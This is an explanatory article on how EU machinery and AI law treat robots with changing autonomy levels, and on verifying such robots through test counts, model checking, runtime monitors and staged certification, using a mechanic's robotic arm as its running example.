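A selector is less suited to the three-zone policy, which changes the arm's level too often for anyone to switch by hand. The manufacturer could perhaps define the whole table as a single mode and show that its protective measures work in every zone. Another rule supports that approach. Generally, only a deliberate human action may start a machine or significantly change its operating conditions, but a machine in automatic mode may make such changes on its own if this doesn't create a hazard.

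### Limits that users can't remove

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This is the kind of limit suggested earlier, which neither a wearer nor her employer can remove.

The rule also affects arms whose wearers write their own body maps. The mechanic could set her arm to stay further from her elbow than the manufacturer requires. She could let it come closer than usual only if the manufacturer had already assessed that distance as safe. Learned preferences would have the same limits. If a robot learned from months of calm meals that its user didn't mind a faster fork, it still couldn't exceed the assessed speed.

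The regulation also requires the measures that protect people from moving parts to take account of the psychological stress that interacting with the machine may cause. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to consider findings such as the rise in skin conductance when a robotic arm approached its wearer, although the regulation sets no numerical limit on stress.

According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, safety components must have an outside assessment if they use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. A component that keeps learning to recognise faces and slows the arm when it detects one would probably need the assessment, because the wearer's safety depends on it. A component that learns which screwdriver the wearer prefers would not need one if a separate, fixed system kept the arm at a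 safe speed.

This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. The robot can then adapt what it offers to do, while ordinary code limits how fast it may move and how close it may come to people.

### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. The act's introduction explains the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. The phrase therefore covers systems with different amounts of autonomy, and a robot whose own level never changes can still count as an AI system.

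Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

So human oversight under the act is meant to vary between situations. A designer could reasonably cite the act to justify more supervision when a robot prepares food for a child with allergies than when it waters plants. But the provider must show that the chosen oversight is sufficient, and the act doesn't allow a system to operate without oversight because it has judged its user too busy.

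Article 14 won't apply directly to most robots that count as machinery, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act in which only a few articles apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements for human oversight. The main dates are now:

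| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for certain listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in products such as some medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

For about 18 months, an AI-controlled robot could therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on correction and planned actions, but not the fuller oversight requirements that the Commission still has to write. A feeding robot sold as a medical device might come directly under Article 14 from August 2028, if its risk class requires an outside assessment.

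The AI Act also restricts the use of some user cues. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A garage probably couldn't speed up a mechanic's extra arm because her face showed boredom, but it might be able to stop the arm near her face when she showed signs of stress, if the purpose was safety. This fits the idea of letting involuntary signals make a robot more cautious but not less.

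### Changes that the manufacturer planned

Both European laws distinguish changes that the manufacturer planned from those it didn't. The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A software update can therefore count.

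If a machine is designed to change its own behaviour, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from those changes, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. For example, a company selling a robotic arm that learns its wearer's habits has to consider how the arm might behave after learning, and prevent changes that could be dangerous.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, included it in the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An unplanned change that affects the system's legal compliance or alters its intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment.

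The July 2026 amendment doesn't list this exemption among the provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery. This may make little difference, because the Machinery Regulation's own definition already excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. But manufacturers would benefit from clear guidance on how precisely they must describe a planned change. For example, "the arm may increase its distance from the elbow from 10 to 20 cm" is easy to assess, unlike "the arm will adapt to its wearer", which could describe almost anything.

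The United States has a comparable rule for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The rule could apply to an assistive robot that needs the agency's authorisation, but not to a simple feeding aid that is exempt.

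These rules on modification concern changes to a system's design or its learned behaviour. When the mechanic's arm moves from her hand to her face and starts asking for permission, nobody has modified it, because both responses were in the table from the beginning. Such switches might need only one assessment, even if they happen hundreds of times a day. If the arm learns that she always agrees and stops asking, it has changed the table, and even one change of this kind might need a new assessment.

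### Do these laws favour fixed levels?

The European rules do not require a robot to keep one level of autonomy. They favour variation that the manufacturer has described and assessed beforehand, much as the UN's driving rules let a car drive itself only under conditions specified in advance.

A fixed table fits these rules best. Adaptable control also fits them, as long as every setting the user can choose is safe. Adaptive control is possible too, since a machine in automatic mode may change its operating conditions by itself. But the manufacturer has to show that no change will create a hazard, which is much harder when the change depends on an estimate of the user's intentions than when it depends on the position of the arm.

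The laws may still lead companies to choose fixed levels of autonomy, because each extra level can add tests and documents. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple uses of robots. A small company could save money by selling an arm that always asks before acting, even if one that asks only near the face would serve its customers better.

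A company still has to do the assessment if its robot has a single autonomy level. For example, the manufacturer of an arm that always acts without asking has to consider what happens when the arm reaches the wearer's face. If the arm can't recognise a face, the safe option may be for it to move at 0.13 metres per second everywhere or to stay out of reach of the head.

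## Why a fixed level is easier to verify, and how a changing one can be checked

Verifying a robot means showing, by proof, analysis or testing, that it meets a stated requirement. With a fixed level, an engineer has a single rule to check. If the mechanic's robot arm asks for permission near her face but acts alone near her hand, the engineer also has to check that the arm detects its position correctly and changes rules at the right moment.

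### What a second level adds

Every extra level adds behaviour to check, and robots already face more situations than anyone can test. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) therefore rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify autonomous systems. The paper gives the shared view of industry, university and government members of a working group at the IEEE, an engineering association.

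The software also gets harder to understand. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) describe the part of a self-driving car that makes local decisions, such as whether to stay in its lane. A naive version needs fewer than five states, but one that copes with unusual cases may need three linked state machines with more than 20 states each, or over 8,000 combinations. They consider such a design almost impossible to analyse or debug.

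Parts that work well separately can also fail when one takes over from another. In one self-driving car, a safety system braked hard if the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and another component limited the steering at low speed. On a tight turn next to a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car miss its path, so the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could get stuck lurching in the middle of an intersection. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues blame the problem on badly chosen settings, not a basic flaw in the design.

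Handovers between a machine and a person carry a similar risk. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American workshops, that coordination between a system and its operator may introduce new sources of failure. They add that faults are easier to trace if a system always does the same thing in a given state, whatever the context. A fixed level fits this description, and so does a table, provided that the state includes the body zone. A controller that guesses the mechanic's mood fits it much less well, because an investigator may not be able to reconstruct the guess.

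An arm that changes its level also has to recognise its situation. Many autonomous systems keep a simplified picture of their surroundings, and Leahy and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify that this picture is correct. An arm with a fixed level doesn't need such a picture to choose its level, although it may still need one to avoid hitting anybody.

Finally, the wearer has to know which level is active, and no check of the software alone can rule out mode confusion.

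### Counting the tests

Suppose the arm works in three body zones (hand, chest and face) and every task has four phases (fetching, approaching, handing over and withdrawing), which makes 12 situations. The manufacturer wants 95% confidence that the arm fails less than once in 1,000 trials in each situation.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. Each situation therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing a fixed level in all 12 situations takes 12 × 3,000 = 36,000 trials. Testing a table that assigns one level to each situation takes the same number, because the arm still uses only one level in each. If the user or the software can choose any of three levels in any situation, there are 36 cases to test, which takes 108,000 trials.

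The table takes extra work to verify because the level can switch. If each zone has its own level, the level changes whenever the arm crosses between hand and chest or between chest and face. Two boundaries, two directions and four phases give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 kinds of switch. Under free choice, there are six switches between the three levels in each of the 12 situations, or 72 in total.

| Design | Cases | Trials for cases | Switches | Trials for switches | Hours at 30 seconds per trial |
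|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed level | 12 | 36,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Fixed table | 12 | 36,000 | 16 | 48,000 | 700 |
| Free choice of three levels | 36 | 108,000 | 72 | 216,000 | 2,700 |

So a table more than doubles the testing, but free choice multiplies it by nine. The comparison slightly overstates the testing a fixed level needs, because an arm that always asks doesn't use the zone to decide whether to ask. If an engineer can show this from the code, the asking doesn't need a separate test in every zone. The arm's movements still need testing in all 12 situations.

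A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also far too high near the eyes. With 200 movements into the face zone a day, it would allow one failure every five days. Stricter targets soon become impractical to test. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a car that must have less than one accident per million hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this would take about 3 million accident-free hours. That would take 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, just over a year, during which the public would share the road with unverified cars.

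### When the arm misreads where it is

These counts assume that the arm always detects its zone correctly. Suppose its detector mistakes the face zone for the hand zone once in every 100 entries. If the arm enters the face zone 200 times a day, it will move near the mechanic's face without permission twice a day on average, even if the table and the switching software are both correct.

The usual remedy is a conservative default, which makes the arm treat a place as the face zone unless it is confident that it isn't. Suppose this cuts the dangerous mistakes to 1 in 10,000, but the arm now also asks needlessly on 5% of its movements near the hand. If it makes 2,000 of those a day, and the original detector asked needlessly on 1% of them, the designs compare like this:

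| Design | Face movements without permission | Confirmations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 200 a day | 0 |
| Table, original detector | 2 a day | 218 |
| Table, conservative default | 1 every 50 days | 300 |
| Always asks | none | 2,200 |

With the default, the mechanic has to give 100 needless confirmations a day. If each takes three seconds, she loses five minutes, compared with 100 minutes for an arm that always requires confirmation. She may also start confirming without looking, probably most often with the arm that requires 2,200 confirmations a day.

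The arm is therefore less safe using the table with the original detector than it would be if it always asked, but much safer than if it always acted.

The default works only if the detector reports low confidence when it is wrong. A detector that mistakes a welding mask for a glove with high confidence will do so every time she wears the mask, so its errors may cluster rather than spread evenly over the year. Adding another sensor helps less than it seems to. Two detectors that each fail once in 100 entries will both fail on the same entry once in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated, and glare from a work lamp could blind two cameras at once.

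### Checking every sequence of steps

Engineers can avoid much of the testing of switches between autonomy levels by proving that the switching rules meet a requirement. In model checking, they write a simplified description of the system, and a program checks every sequence of steps the description allows. If a sequence breaks the requirement, the program prints it as a counterexample.

For the arm, the description could record the zone, whether the arm is moving, and whether the mechanic has confirmed. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states. The requirement is that the arm never moves in the face zone without confirmation:

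$$G\,\big((\text{face} \wedge \text{moving}) \rightarrow \text{confirmed}\big)$$

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Suppose the arm may move freely near her hand and chest but has to stop at the edge of the face zone until she confirms. This looks sufficient, but a model checker that lets the wearer move too would find a counterexample with one step:

(chest, moving, not confirmed) → (face, moving, not confirmed)

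The mechanic has leaned forward and brought her face to the arm. No rule about when the arm may enter the face zone can prevent this. The engineer has to make the zone large enough for the arm to stop in time, or change the requirement so that the arm must stop within, say, a tenth of a second.

The check would miss a more worrying fault. Suppose she confirms at nine in the morning so that the arm can straighten her goggles, and the program never deletes the confirmation. At four in the afternoon, the arm could move to her face without her confirming again, and the formula would still be true. The requirement should have been that she confirm *after* the arm reaches the edge of the zone.

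An arm that always asks satisfies the original formula automatically, because it never moves without a confirmation. But that confirmation could be one she gave for a movement near her chest, just before she leaned forward.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that a proof of correctness has two limits. It shows only that a system meets the stated requirement, and it applies to a model of the system rather than the physical machine.

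Combining verification methods can narrow the gap between a robot and the model of it. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. Researchers checked the robot with formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each method to improve the models or requirements of the others.

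The same report describes a home robot whose users can create new behaviours. Researchers model-checked the robot's decision-making and also provided support for verifying the behaviours that users add. A similar tool would make adaptable control much easier to verify. It could check the mechanic's table whenever she edited it, and reject any change that let the arm act alone near her face.

### Changing levels that researchers have checked

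Model checkers can also help design the switching rules. The 2025 survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* reports a shift from verifying finished systems to generating controllers that meet their requirements by construction.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) did this for a simulated car following another on a single-lane road. The automation has three modes. It leaves the driver alone when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high.

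They used a learning algorithm to reduce a psychological simulation of a driver to a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. They then used a tool called UPPAAL to treat the problem as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver, the car in front and sensor errors. The road has a single lane, so passing the car in front would mean hitting it. UPPAAL found a strategy with which the following car never passes the car in front before reaching its destination.

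This proof shows that a system that changes its own level of autonomy can be verified. But the guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the 13-state model, and a real driver might panic, fall asleep or brake to avoid a bird. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose using failures to improve the driver model, but haven't yet done so.

The central safety requirement, that the car not pass the one ahead, is also weak, since a car following one metre behind at high speed would meet it. The first mode is supposed to leave the driver's choice of acceleration unchanged, but in two of the three steps the paper prints for that mode alone, the car's acceleration differs from that choice. A delay could explain this, but checking the safety requirement would never reveal that difference.

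*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that helps someone put on a jacket. If the garment snags, the robot can ask the person for help, try to free it alone or stop. The model has ten task states, with a probability for each step. The requirements include completing at least 90% of attempts and abandoning fewer than 10%.

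Instead of running a model checker during dressing, Rafiq and colleagues worked out formulas in advance. The robot can update its probabilities from what it senses and put them into the formulas, which takes very little computing. For the chance that a snag gets worse undetected, the paper gives:

$$P = \frac{100\,p_3 p_2 + 98\,p_2 - 99}{88\,p_2 - 100}$$

In this model, p₂ is the probability of detecting a possible snag, and p₃ is the probability that the robot then only keeps monitoring it. With p₃ at zero, the chance of failure is 52% when p₂ is 0.90 and 15% when p₂ is 0.99. Every undetected snag that gets worse ends in an abandoned task, so meeting the 10% limit would require p₂ to be about 0.998. Both this scheme and the mechanic's arm depend on their detectors for safety.

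The formula also needs correcting or restricting. Rafiq and colleagues write that the risk rises with p₃, but in the formula it falls. If p₂ is 0.9 and p₃ is 0.5, the formula gives −1.6, which cannot be a probability. They evaluated only the formulas, and the model leaves out the robot's detailed movements. The work shows how a robot could check its own choice between asking and acting, but it does not yet show that a real dressing robot would be safe.

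### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Many robots are too complicated to model completely. Engineers can instead add a runtime monitor, a simple component that they check separately and that overrides the main controller when it is about to break a limit. In the Simplex design, a complex controller does the normal work, and a switch hands over to a simple, verified controller while the simple one can still keep the system safe. Engineers must verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the complex one.

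Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a monitor to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. It has one rule, which is to stop if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. They used a model checker to verify this property:

$$G\,(\text{too close} \rightarrow F\,\text{stopped})$$

F means "eventually". They also used three automatic proofs to show that a small program between the controller and the wheels sends a speed of zero whenever the monitor requests a stop, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

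The safety rule requires the robot to stop immediately, but the model checker can't express a deadline, so the proof would also hold for a robot that stopped an hour later. At half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole 5 cm before braking began. The proof also covers only what the monitor has recorded as true, so it doesn't show that the wheels have stopped or that the laser scanner has measured the distance correctly.

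The monitor and main controller also share the scanner and the computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues want to separate the monitor from the controller in a final version. They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example near something hazardous. Leahy and colleagues argue more generally that a monitor can detect when a car's brakes have weakened, but it can't decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether.

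*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a monitor for robot arms that builds the fallback into every movement. In each control cycle, the monitor plans a short step towards the goal, followed by a braking movement. It then calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be during that time. If the arm can't reach the person, or could hit them only with less energy than the limit for that body part, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking movement that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest and takes a new step only if it can safely brake afterwards, it always has a verified way to stop.

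This guarantee holds even when nobody can predict the controller's next move, which makes the method attractive for robots that learn. A monitor can therefore remove the need to trust the controller, but the sensors must still measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system for this.

### Approving one use at a time

Even a well-monitored robot may meet conditions its designers never considered. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, tested a method for handling such conditions on a simulated crewless ship. ("ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for.) The ship updates a model of how one situation leads to another. If the risk of failure is too high, it treats the worst situation as off limits and checks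 the model again.

The fixed controller broke the requirements in all 20 disturbed versions of the simulation, while the adapting one met them in 14 by excluding up to four situations. But the requirements were lenient, allowing a near-collision with a probability of up to 95% over the next 50 situations. In the model, a ship that reaches an excluded situation also stops and nothing more happens, although another vessel could still hit it.

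The calculation gets harder as the number of situations grows. The number of states grows in proportion, but if every situation can lead to every other, the number of transitions grows with the square. Twelve situations have 144 possible transitions and 36 have 1,296, counting those that lead back to the same situation. (Vázquez and colleagues call this growth exponential, which would be much faster.)

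*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators approve specific pairs of use and context, and revise the list as evidence comes in. The paper compares this with how US regulators first approve a drug for limited uses. Testing starts in the laboratory, moves to real settings where testers look for conditions that make the system fail, and ends with monitored use in the approved contexts. A system that runs into problems can go back to an earlier stage.

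Their example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Suppose the drone loses its connection on 1% of flights in a suburb and 10% in a city, where buildings block the signal, and a robot is underneath 2% of the time. The chance of landing on the robot is then 0.02% per flight in the suburb and 0.2% in the city. If the limit is 0.1%, the regulator can approve deliveries only in the suburb. It might approve them in the city later if the drone could always reach a landing area on a roof.

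A list of approved pairs looks much like a table of autonomy levels. A regulator could first let the mechanic's robot arm act alone near her hand, then let it cross in front of her chest after several months of supervised use. Until then, the arm would ask before crossing, and it might stay away from her face altogether. The manufacturer wouldn't need to verify every situation before selling the arm, but early users would bear some of the risk from problems not yet found.

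This is a proposal, and the paper doesn't test whether it prevents accidents. Regulators would also need requirements to check against. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found that most standards at the time barely covered autonomy or uncertainty, if at all. The newer European rules on machines do mention autonomy.

### What learned components leave unproved

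Detectors of faces and hands are usually neural networks, which learn from examples. Researchers can prove some facts about these networks, such as that no small change in the brightness of a particular image will change the network's output. Farrell and colleagues report steady work on such proofs, but the methods still work poorly on large networks and can express only a limited range of requirements.

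It is harder to state what the network should do. "Never mistake a face for a hand" is clear to a person, but nobody can define a face precisely in terms of pixels. Farrell and colleagues call for new languages to specify how vision systems should behave, including those that are right only with some probability. Leahy and colleagues consider verifying the decisions of opaque AI an unsolved problem.

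Engineers can avoid looking inside the detector by treating it as a component with a known error rate. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a farm robot whose designers represented its perception system this way in a model checker. They had difficulty modelling the person and the robot, which each act at their own pace, because the tool uses a single clock. The error rate also has to come from tests, so this approach still requires thousands of trials, and the result applies only to conditions like those tested.

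Learned controllers are easier to contain because a monitor can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. But this doesn't prove that the controller will do anything useful. For example, an arm could meet every safety requirement yet freeze whenever the mechanic needed a screwdriver.

### A correct robot with the wrong rule

A fixed level can have the same problem. An engineer might prove that the mechanic's arm never moves without her permission. If the arm is holding up a gearbox that starts to slip, it will wait for her permission before tightening its grip. The proof is valid, but the requirement is wrong for that situation.

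Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that many failures of autonomous systems occur when the system works properly but implements an idea of success that its users don't share. Such mismatches often appear only when untrained people start using the system.

Some rules can't always be followed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two from Singapore's driving handbooks, which tell drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and not to cross a double white line. If a vehicle is parked beside such a line and the lane is too narrow, a car has to break one of the rules to get past. A car that always followed both would be easy to verify, but it couldn't pass until the parked vehicle moved.

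Defenders of fixed levels can reply that a manufacturer should exclude situations that its robot can't handle. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within carefully limited conditions, and that these limits are often deliberate and appropriate. Fisher and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a system that does fewer jobs may be able to do them with more autonomy. For example, the mechanic's robot arm could always act alone if its only job were passing light tools to her hand.

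But if software has to enforce the exclusion, the arm again needs to recognise its situation. To avoid ever acting near the face, it has to detect the face, and a detector that fails once in 100 entries will fail as often under a "stay away" rule as under an "ask first" rule. A written warning needs no detector, but the mechanic has to remember it while she is busy.

A physical limit is more dependable. If the arm is too short to reach the user's head however she bends, nobody has to verify a face detector. She would have to push up her own goggles, which is a minor inconvenience, but a feeding robot can't be limited this way because it has to reach the user's mouth.
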